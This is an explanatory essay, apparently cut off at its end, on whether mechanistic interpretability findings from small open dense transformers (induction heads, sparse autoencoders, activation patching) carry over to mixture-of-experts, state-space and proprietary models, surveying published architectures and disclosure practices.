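# Do mechanisms found in open dense transformers carry over to models with other architectures?

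## How researchers look inside a dense transformer

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most language models today are transformers or descend from them. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations inside such a network produce its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, then test it. By the paper's standard, people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or to do something practical, such as control it more precisely.

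Researchers have done most of this work on fairly small, dense transformers that were trained only on text and whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or word fragment, the unit in which the model reads and writes). Many newer models differ in one or more of these ways, and whether the findings carry over to them is an open problem. The answer depends a good deal on how a dense transformer works and on what the tools for studying it require.

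### One token's path through the model

Most later work relies on the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the model splits the text into tokens and looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers.

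Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each contains several heads that run in parallel. A head turns the residual stream at every position into a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at an earlier position $j$ sets a weight $A_{ij}$, and the head then adds up the values in proportion to those weights:

$$A = \text{softmax}(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x), \qquad \text{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

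The $W$ matrices are learned, and softmax converts raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. The table $A$ determines which tokens a head reads from, and $W_O W_V$ separately determines what information the head takes from them and how it writes that information to the stream. Heads in the same layer do not interact, and each adds its own result to the stream. A head typically works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so many heads can write to different parts of the stream.

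The feed-forward layer (often called an MLP) handles each position on its own, a "token-wise" operation in the terms of *Birth of a Transformer* (2023). Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, give the form common in current models:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

In a gated feed-forward layer, two matrices each expand the input into a longer vector. One vector scales the other entry by entry, and the entries of the result are the layer's neurons. A third matrix then maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they are the part early researchers understood least. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues left them out and studied attention-only models with at most two layers.

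After $L$ pairs of layers, the stream at a given position is just a sum:

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the token's embedding, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are the vectors added by the attention and feed-forward layers at depth $l$. The model rescales the sum to a standard size, giving $z$, and takes its dot product with a learned vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary, a step called the unembedding. A softmax turns the resulting scores, $\text{logit}_t = z \cdot u_t$, into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "Rome" has the highest probability.

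### Reading contributions off the sum

The sum makes one method almost free. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, set it out for the difference between two candidate answers. Let $v = u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}}$, and let $s$ be the factor by which the model rescales the stream. Then

$$\log P(\text{Rome}) - \log P(\text{Paris}) = z \cdot v = \frac{1}{s}\Big(h^{(0)} \cdot v + \sum_{l} \big(a^{(l)} \cdot v + m^{(l)} \cdot v\big)\Big)$$

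Each term measures how much one layer pushes the output toward "Rome" and away from "Paris", and an attention layer's term can be split into one number per head. This method is called direct logit attribution. A related method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to the partial sum after a middle layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there.

Because $s$ depends on the whole vector, removing one component rescales all the others, so the terms are not quite independent. Herbst and colleagues use the standard approximation, which treats the rescaling as linear around the final state and makes the contributions approximately additive. A more serious limit is that the method measures only direct contributions. A head can be essential to the answer and still score close to zero if it acts through a later layer that reads and transforms its output.

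### Features, superposition and the tools for finding them

Attribution identifies which component influenced the output, but not what the component represents. Inspecting single neurons, the obvious unit, mostly fails to show this. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and that attention heads have the same problem.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. It treats a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this is French", as a direction $W_i$ in the space of activations. When several features are present with strengths $f_i$, the activation vector is the weighted sum $\sum_i f_i W_i$. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store far more features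 than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, since each active feature also registers faintly as others, but this does little harm when features seldom occur together.

The toy model behind this claim squeezes a list of features $f$ through a narrow layer and tries to recover it. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025):

$$x = Wf, \qquad f' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$$

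ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which filters out some of the interference between features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with a ReLU to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how much of this holds in real networks.

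If activations really are sums of a few features from a long list, one can try to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes it as inverting the toy model's map. *LangFIR* (2026) gives the standard equations for an activation vector $x$:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

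Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ toward $x$ while keeping most entries of $f(x)$ at zero, using a penalty on the size of the entries, a rule that keeps only the $K$ largest (TopK), or a learned cut-off (JumpReLU). The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ serve as the dictionary of feature directions, and a researcher reads the texts on which an entry is active to guess what that entry represents. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses dictionaries eight times as wide as the residual stream, with 64 entries active per token. At that ratio, a dictionary for a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B would have 32,768 candidate features.

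The reconstruction always loses some information. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) trained SAEs on activations from 500 million tokens at one layer of that model. For its main experiments, it kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, which can still leave nearly 15% unexplained. Few people train their own SAEs. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), for example, uses public collections for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. A crosscoder applies the same idea to two models at once to show which features they share.

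Probes work from the other end. The researcher starts with a concept, collects examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier on the model's activations, usually $P(\text{concept}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is an activation vector and $\sigma$ squashes the result to between 0 and 1. Herbst and colleagues use a variant that also measures how widely a concept spreads over neurons. They rank each neuron $j$ by the gap in its average activation,

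$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{concept present}] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{concept absent}]\,\big|$$

and let the classifier see only the top $k$. If it succeeds with $k = 1$, the layer has something close to a dedicated neuron for the concept. A successful probe shows that the information is there for a classifier to find. It doesn't show that the model uses it, and Sharkey and colleagues count this gap between correlation and cause among the field's open problems.

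### Testing causes by patching

Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out what it uses to produce an answer. In activation patching, they overwrite an internal activation with one from a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure using two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" (clean) and "The Louvre is in" (corrupted). Researchers run the model on one prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the other prompt, overwrite one chosen activation with the saved copy, and measure how the answer changes. They repeat this for every component of interest. Because everything the two prompts have in common stays fixed, the effect reflects only the difference between them, which here is the landmark.

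The usual yardstick, as in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), is the logit difference $LD = \text{logit}(\text{Rome}) - \text{logit}(\text{Paris})$. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of a language model that is not a transformer, puts it on a common scale:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{\left|LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}\right|}$$

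When the clean run gives the right answer, a score of 1 means the patched model behaves as the unpatched model does on the clean prompt, and a score of 0 means it behaves as the unpatched model does on the corrupted one. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1.

The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Corrupting any of these parts breaks the answer. Restoring the head alone does not bring "Prize" back, because the "Peace" embedding is still wrong; only restoring the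 neuron does.

Redundancy can have the opposite effect, making a head look much less important than it is. Some models have backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

### A worked example: the induction head

A circuit is a set of model parts and the connections among them that together produce a given behavior. The best-understood circuit completes repeated patterns. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model) assigns a high probability to "athan" coming next. More generally, when a text runs A B … A, the model predicts B.

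Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in 2021 from the weights of a two-layer model. It needs two attention heads. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and writes that token's identity into the stream, so B's position now contains the information that A came before it. In the later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second A. This query matches the key at B's position, which contains that information, so nearly all the attention weight goes to B. The head then copies B into the stream at the final position, in a form that raises B's logit.

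Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* why one layer isn't enough. A head computes its attention score only from the contents of two positions, and without the mark, the position of B contains no trace of A. They tested this by altering the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token. One-layer models, which otherwise gain little from a longer context, then showed the same sharp improvement as deeper ones. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that ordinary heads learn the mechanism during standard training, in a model with just two attention layers of one head each.

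The account also predicts the result of a patching experiment. The clean prompt is A B … A, and the corrupted prompt replaces the first A with some other token. If researchers copy the previous-token head's output at B's position from the corrupted run into the clean one, the mark should disappear, so the induction head should find no match and B's logit should fall.

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter version on a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Path patching replaces the signal along chosen routes between components instead of a component's whole output. They listed the routes required by the standard explanation, replaced the signal along every other route into the induction heads with activations from unrelated text, and measured how much the model's loss changed. On their scale, 100%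 means the loss didn't change on any example, and 0% means the explanation does no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter.

The textbook account of induction captured 28.2% of what the induction heads in a tiny model do on ordinary web text. Adding routes through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the figure to 48.6%, and letting the heads match on a window of three recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. One of the two induction heads also raised the probability that earlier tokens would recur, whatever had come before them. Including this behavior, called parroting, brought the figure to 73.5%. The textbook mechanism is therefore real, but it leaves out most of what these heads do, even in a model this small.

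Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior. On a random sequence of tokens that repeats, it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's probability. When they disabled these heads in small attention-only models, the models lost almost all of their ability to predict better with more context. For their largest models, with up to 13 billion parameters, they had no such experiments and relied on correlations, which are weaker evidence. They also saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its *position*, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. Both mechanisms fit the behavioral definition, so two dense transformers can share a behavior but produce it differently.

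### What the methods take for granted

All of these tools need access to the model's internals, and most also depend on four properties of the dense, text-only transformer. These properties are easy to overlook because all the models researchers first studied had them.

Layer outputs add up in one residual stream. Direct logit attribution and the logit lens are direct applications of this property, and path patching relies on it to separate one route through the model from another. Researchers also usually apply SAEs and probes to the residual stream because anything one layer passes to a later one has to appear there.

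Each feed-forward layer applies the same function to every token. Neuron 500 in layer 10 has the same incoming and outgoing weights whether the token is a comma or a surname, so it makes sense to collect the texts that activate it most, average its activation over a dataset, or copy its activation from one prompt into another.

Attention is an explicit table of weights over earlier tokens, and the whole description of the induction head depends on this. Researchers can look up the attention weight from the second A to B. Because every earlier token keeps its own key and value, they can also corrupt those of a single token without changing the others.

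Several methods for looking inside a dense transformer depend on the fact that it works with text tokens. Patching requires pairs of prompts that line up position by position and differ in one word. The test for induction heads requires random sequences from a fixed vocabulary. The unembedding gives each output direction a readable name only because each direction corresponds to a token.

Activation patching requires less than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or probes do. The researcher only needs to be able to overwrite an activation and to find its counterpart in another run. SAEs also assume that activations are sparse sums of directions, and probes depend on well-chosen labels.

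## What it means for a mechanism to transfer, and the argument that architecture prevents it

People can agree on every measurement of two models and still disagree about whether a mechanism carried over, because "the same mechanism" has several meanings. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data. Trott suggests comparing circuits by their function, their position in the network, when they form during training, how they connect to other parts of the model, and where they lie in weight or activation space.

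For models with different architectures, it helps to separate five levels:

| Level | What the two models share | What this means for induction |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | The same outputs on the same inputs | Both predict B after A B … A |
| Features | Activations that track the same properties of the input | Both represent "the token before this one was A" |
| Algorithm | The same intermediate steps | Both attach A's identity to B's position, then search for A |
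| Components | The same kind of part, at a similar depth, for each step | Both use an early previous-token head and a later induction head |
| Directions | The same vectors for the same features | One model's vector for "the token before this one was A" works unchanged in the other |

Two models can produce the same behavior with different algorithms, as GPT-2 and the two-layer toy transformer seem to do when they complete repeated patterns.

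The same component can also form in different layers of different models. Trott studied previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, a family of open-weight dense transformers, using nine versions of each size that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Strong heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, and a single curve closely fitted their growth in all the models ($R^2 = 0.95$). Their location was much less regular, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott measured where these heads attend but not what they contribute to the output.

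Exact directions are the least likely to transfer. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares seeds of a two-layer transformer and of Pythia-70m, and finds that two seeds of the same model learn the same features only up to a rotation $R$ of the activation space. If an activation $h$ in one model corresponds to $Rh$ in the other, a probe $w$ copied across unchanged computes $w \cdot Rh$, which generally differs from the original value $w \cdot h$. The rotated probe $Rw$ works because $Rw \cdot Rh = w \cdot h$. A rotation requires both spaces to have the same number of dimensions, so models of different widths need a more general map.

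### Transfer of methods

Whether analysis methods work on a new architecture is a separate question from whether mechanisms carry over to it. In their 2025 review of open problems, Sharkey and colleagues write that the vast majority of mechanistic research has covered three families: convolutional image models, BERT-style text models and GPT-style text models. They call the generalizability of the findings "a somewhat open question". They note that techniques developed on transformers have also worked on certain state-space models, whose layers compress earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size, but they say less about whether the conclusions carry over. Most researchers study only transformers, so they cannot tell which of their observations are specific to transformers.

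A method can transfer to a new architecture even if the mechanism doesn't. For example, activation patching may work on the new model and show that it solves the task differently. A mechanism can also transfer when a method doesn't, since two models might follow the same algorithm although only one of them has attention weights to inspect.

### A hard case: one lookup, two kinds of memory

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models from scratch on a lookup task. The model reads pairs of keys and values, then a single key, and has to return that key's value:

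A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

A transformer can keep a separate record of every token, while Mamba, a state-space model, has to fit everything it will need into a fixed-size memory. Arora and colleagues also tested Based, which alternates linear attention with short convolutions. Linear attention also has a fixed-size memory, and short convolutions are small filters that mix each token with its near neighbors.

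They replaced the first C with another token, which removes the information needed to answer. They then restored the original activation at one position, at the input to the second layer. If restoring it at the value (the 3) rescues the answer, the first layer has attached the key to the value and a later layer does the lookup, as in induction. If restoring it at the final C rescues the answer, the first layer has already done the whole lookup. With 32 pairs in the prompt and activations of 256 dimensions, the models gave the correct answer these probabilities:

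| Model | Intact prompt | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

On this evidence, the transformer and Mamba behave much alike but use different algorithms. Arora and colleagues then looked inside Mamba's layers and found evidence that complicates this conclusion. Each layer applies a short convolution before it updates its memory, and without that convolution Mamba could not learn the task at all. Of the ten Mamba models that had some success, nine used the first layer's convolution to carry the key's information forward to the *next* key, which in the example means from C to F. At F, the layer can then store C and 3 as a pair, and the memory returns 3 when C comes up again. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and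 colleagues (2024) found the same shift by one position in a Mamba model trained on ordinary text, and also traced it to the convolution.

Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction, since it first associates key with value and then retrieves. That is fair at the level of detail they chose, but Mamba doesn't fit the more specific description, in which one layer attaches the key at the value's position and the next layer searches for it. A claim that two models share an algorithm should therefore specify which interventions should affect both in the same way. Corrupting the key ruins the answer in both models, but restoring it at the value's position rescues the answer only in the transformer. A monitoring tool that looked for the association at that position would miss it in this Mamba.

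The architectural label also predicted the result poorly. Based has no softmax attention, the standard kind that can look up any earlier token, yet its result still matched the transformer's. On a second task, in which keys and values need not be adjacent, Mamba without its convolutions did learn the two-layer version of induction. These are small models on artificial tasks, so the percentages themselves may not carry over to full language models. In hybrid models, which combine softmax attention with alternatives such as linear attention, it can be hard to tell which part does the lookup. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that removing the earliest linear-attention layer cuts retrieval accuracy to at most 0.05, even with every softmax layer intact.

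### The argument from architecture

The argument against applying open-model findings to proprietary models has three premises:

1. Frontier proprietary models differ in architecture from the open models that researchers have studied.
2. A difference in architecture changes mechanisms.
3. Outsiders cannot check the mechanisms of a proprietary model.

If all three hold, findings from the studied models do not license claims about the proprietary one.

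#### Do the architectures differ?

The argument from architecture is easiest to make against the small dense transformers that most of the literature studies, but frontier open-weight models have changed as well, and researchers have begun to study the new designs. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, ran one patching experiment on twelve models, from dense transformers to hybrids such as Nemotron-H, which has attention in only four of its 52 layers. The relevant comparison is therefore between a proprietary model and the most similar open model that anyone has examined. A developer's decision not to disclose a model's design is also not evidence that the design is unusual.

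Developers could settle the question by disclosing the architectures of their frontier models. Without that disclosure, researchers can list the design choices a frontier model could plausibly include and check whether anyone has studied an open model with each of them, ideally in combination. The premise still stands for any choice that no open model shares.

#### Does architecture change mechanisms?

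The main objection to the argument that architecture prevents transfer is the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar data end up with similar solutions. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They studied image models and reported finding neurons that detect curves in every non-trivial one they had examined carefully. They called the claim deliberately speculative and compared it to an early claim about how cells form that turned out to be badly wrong.

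Later work has given the idea some support. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites studies that found similar representations in models with different starting weights, widths and architectures, and found that the similarity grows as models get larger and better. If that trend continues, frontier models may resemble one another more than the small models in most experiments do.

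Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, supplied early counter-evidence. They trained small networks on a family of tasks that includes clock arithmetic: given $a$ and $b$ on a clock with $n$ hours, return $a + b$, wrapping around at $n$. The algorithm they found turns each number into a rotation, combines the two rotations and scores every candidate answer $c$. Leaving out the weight on each term, the score is

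$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k \in K} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{n}\,(a + b - c)\right)$$

Every term reaches its maximum at the right answer, whatever the rotation speed $k$, so many different sets of speeds $K$ work. For other tasks in the family, more general matrices replace the rotations. Networks of different architectures consistently learned this algorithm, but which matrices they used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them varied even between seeds. The networks shared an algorithm but differed in their features, so the five levels do not form a strict hierarchy.

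Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for *weak* universality, in which models share general principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily, and against *strong* universality, in which the same features and circuits appear in every model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the terms slightly differently, using weak universality to mean that algorithms converge and strong universality to mean that internal representations converge too. Under either definition, researchers could reuse detailed findings with little rechecking only if strong universality held.

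The evidence is mixed, partly because studies differ widely in what they count as equivalent (*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, 2025). Zhong and colleagues (2023) reported that networks trained on modular addition, the clock task above, could learn quite different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that, under certain conditions on the learned embeddings, those same networks share one geometry. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026), however, argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems, biological and artificial, contradict strong claims of universality even where those systems share some representations.

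Much of the disagreement eases once the level of comparison is explicit. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two models that process code and finds that both have circuits for the same concepts, but that the circuits differ in location and structure. Two models are too few to show whether architecture, data or chance caused the differences. Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating architecture by comparing a Pythia model with a Mamba model of similar size, trained on the same dataset with the same tokens. When they matched each Pythia feature to its closest counterpart, the average correlation was 0.74 for Mamba and 0.76 for a second Pythia with a different seed. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. Individual neurons, however, showed almost no match between the two architectures.

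The premise is thus weak for features, at least in models of this size. For algorithms, the lookup experiments show that architecture can matter, depending on how finely one describes the steps. For components and directions, the premise is true but hardly needed, since changing the seed is enough to change them. To settle the question for a particular mechanism, researchers would need to vary only the architecture, train several seeds of each version, and check whether the mechanism differs more between architectures than between seeds. Training that many large models is expensive, and Trott concedes that most released models come without multiple seeds.

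#### Can outsiders check?

If universality fails, Chughtai and colleagues recommend automated tools that interpret the important models directly. Outsiders cannot do that without a proprietary model's weights.

Outsiders can still run some tests on a closed model's outputs. Chlenski and colleagues show that if a service returns log-probabilities, an outsider can delete a sentence from the prompt, measure how far the answer shifts, and compare the result with an open model's. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because log-probabilities weren't available for those models.

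Output tests are better at refuting transfer than at confirming it. Two models that respond differently to the same deletions are not doing the same computation throughout, but models that respond alike may still produce those responses through different computations, as the two versions of induction do. To confirm that a specific mechanism is present, a developer or auditor with access to the weights would need to write down what the open-model finding predicts for a particular intervention before carrying out that intervention on the proprietary model.

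## What is known about the architectures of open and proprietary models

The argument from architecture starts with the claim that frontier proprietary models differ in design from the open models that researchers have studied. Developers of open-weight models publish their designs in detail because others need them to run the weights, while developers of proprietary models publish far less. Researchers can therefore easily measure how much the newest open models differ from the small dense transformers in the interpretability literature, but it is much harder to tell whether proprietary models differ in the same way.

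### The leading open-weight models

The largest open-weight models of 2026 are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Their feed-forward layers consist of many small networks called experts, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. Many designs add one or two shared experts that process every token. Model names often include both the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. For example, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active.

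The figures below come from the developers' own documents. For DeepSeek, a Chinese company, these are the technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). For Moonshot AI, which publishes as Kimi, and Alibaba's Qwen team, they are model cards, the specification sheets that accompany the weights. In the attention column, recurrent layers have a fixed-size memory, like Mamba's, and sparse attention limits each token's attention to a selected subset of the preceding context.

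| Model | Total / active parameters | Routed experts used | Attention | Context (tokens) | Inputs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T / 49B | 6 of 384 | Sparse layers alternating with heavily compressed ones | 1 million | Text | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B / 13B | 6 of 256 | As in V4-Pro | 1 million | Text | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552B / 16B | 6 of 384 | Sparse, with selections shared across layers | 1 million | Text, images | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
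| Kimi K3 | 2.8T / 104B | 16 of 896 | 69 recurrent layers, 24 softmax | 1,048,576 | Text, images, video | Kimi |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B / 17B | 10 of 512 | 45 recurrent layers, 15 softmax | 262,144, extensible to 1,010,000 | Text, images, video | Qwen |

These models are similarly sparse, each using about 2% of its routed experts and 3% to 5% of its parameters on a given token.

The number of active parameters can also depend on whether the model is processing a prompt or generating text. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, but most prompt tokens pass through only the first 20, so 8 billion parameters are active while it processes the prompt and 16 billion while it generates text. In DeepSeek's deployment, the last 20 layers process only the final 128 tokens of the prompt. A researcher who wanted to patch layer 30 at an early prompt token would find no activation there. The total of 552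 billion parameters also excludes 196 billion in Engram, a lookup memory whose entries depend only on the input tokens.

The designs differ in their attention layers. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 keep softmax attention in about a quarter of their layers and use recurrent layers for the rest. DeepSeek uses no recurrent layers. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the sparse layers merge the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, and each token attends to 1,024 entries selected by a small indexer. With a million-token prompt, that is about 0.4% of the 250,000 entries. The heavily compressed layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all entries. All layers also attend directly to the most recent 128 tokens.

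DeepSeek did this to reduce computation and memory use. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a context length of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per generated token as its predecessor V3.2, and 10% as much memory for stored keys and values. V3.2 is also an MoE model, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active.

The residual stream has also changed. The DeepSeek-V4 models carry four parallel copies of it and remix them at every layer. In V4-Pro, the copies total 28,672 numbers per token position, compared with 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Kimi K3 uses a different scheme, called Attention Residuals, to improve the flow of information across layers (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Researchers would need to check that direct logit attribution still works on these models before using it.

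*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, a survey by An, Lu and colleagues (2026), gives parameter counts for several other recent open-weight models. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters and Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion, both with 17 billion active. GLM-5V-Turbo has 744 billion, with 40 billion active. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which takes in text, images, sound and video, has 30 billion, with 3 billion active. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes another open-weight model, with 375 billion parameters and 23 billion active. IBM's Granite 4.0-H goes furthest in replacing attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* reports that only four of its 40 layers use softmax attention and the rest are recurrent.

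The architectures of dense models have also changed. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports that in OLMo 3, an open dense model from the research institute Ai2, three of every four layers can attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. In GPT-2, every head can attend to every earlier token, so an account of a GPT-2 circuit would need checking even in a dense model like OLMo 3.

Models with nearly the same name can also have very different designs. Between V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek widened the layers from 4,096 to 5,120 dimensions, dropped the heavily compressed attention, split the network into two halves with different functions, added the lookup memory and trained on images from the start. Outsiders know this because DeepSeek published reports on both models. A proprietary developer could make equally large changes between similarly numbered versions without disclosing them.

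### What proprietary developers disclose

The benchmark table on Qwen's model card shows how disclosure differs between open and proprietary models. It lists Moonshot's earlier open model as "K2.5-1T-A32B", which includes the total and active parameter counts, but lists GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro by name alone. An and colleagues surveyed only models with verified architectures and parameter counts, and their survey has no row for GPT, Claude or Gemini.

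Google discloses more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024) describes Gemini 1.5 Pro as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. The Gemini 2.5 report (2025) describes that generation the same way, with native support for text, images and audio, and the Gemini 3 Pro model card (2025) repeats the description. These models accept about a million tokens, and Google tested retrieval with Gemini 1.5 Pro on inputs of up to ten million. Google does not give the parameter count, number of experts or layout of attention layers for any of them.

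OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a transformer-style model that accepts text and images, but omits further details of the architecture, including the model's size, for competitive and safety reasons. Rumors that GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model have circulated since, often with parameter counts, but OpenAI has not confirmed them in its reports. The GPT-5 system card (2025) mentions a router, but this router chooses which of several models answers a request, so it is not evidence that any of those models contains experts.

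In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight, text-only MoE models. The larger one has about 117 billion parameters, with 5.1 billion active, and uses 4 of 128 experts per token. Its attention layers alternate between covering the whole prompt and covering a window of 128 tokens. OpenAI evidently knows how to build MoE models and thought the design good enough to release, which makes it more likely that its proprietary models also use MoE. But this is far from a disclosure, since a company can have good reasons to choose one design for weights that others will run on their own hardware and another for its own data centers.

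Anthropic's system cards for its 2025 Claude models describe safety tests in detail and training data in outline, but give no parameter counts, layer counts or information about experts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, shows that the earlier Claude 3 Sonnet had a residual stream. The team trained sparse autoencoders on activations from that stream, about halfway through the model's layers, and found interpretable features with a method developed on small transformers. Anthropic has not disclosed whether the model's feed-forward layers contained experts.

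| Model | Experts | Attention layout | Context (tokens) | Inputs | How the facts are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Yes, number undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 1 million | Text, images, sound, video | Google states them |
| GPT-4 | Rumor only | Undisclosed | 8,192 or 32,768 at launch | Text, images | OpenAI states context and inputs |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 400,000 | Text, images | OpenAI states context and inputs |
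| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 200,000, or 1 million in a test version | Text, images | Anthropic states context and inputs |

The developers have not disclosed total or active parameter counts for any model in this table. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and a statement about one generation may not hold for the next.

Developers publish how much text a model accepts and whether it can read images because customers need to know, but neither fact reveals much about the architecture. Kimi K3 accepts a million tokens using recurrent layers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts a million without them, so a closed model with a million-token window could use either design or an unpublished one. The cost figures suggest that any developer serving very long prompts has a strong incentive to avoid full softmax attention in every layer, but they don't indicate which alternative it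 would choose.

The term "natively multimodal" is also imprecise. An and colleagues reserve "early fusion" for models that have no separate encoders and map every kind of input into one shared space. Qwen uses the same term for Qwen3.5, which has a separate vision encoder. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has one too, although it was trained on images from the start of language-model training. Google's description of Gemini as natively multimodal therefore doesn't establish whether images pass through a separate encoder before they reach the main network. The timing of image training and the presence of an encoder could both affect whether a feature found in a text-only model would also respond to pictures.

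Some closed services run models with publicly known architectures. Alibaba sells access to Qwen3.5-Plus, which Qwen's model card identifies as the hosted version of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with a longer default context and built-in tools. Customers can reach Qwen3.5-Plus only over the internet, but they can look up its architecture and download the corresponding weights.

### The models that interpretability researchers have used

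Four models or model families account for a large share of the published circuits, features and probes. All are dense and take only text as input.

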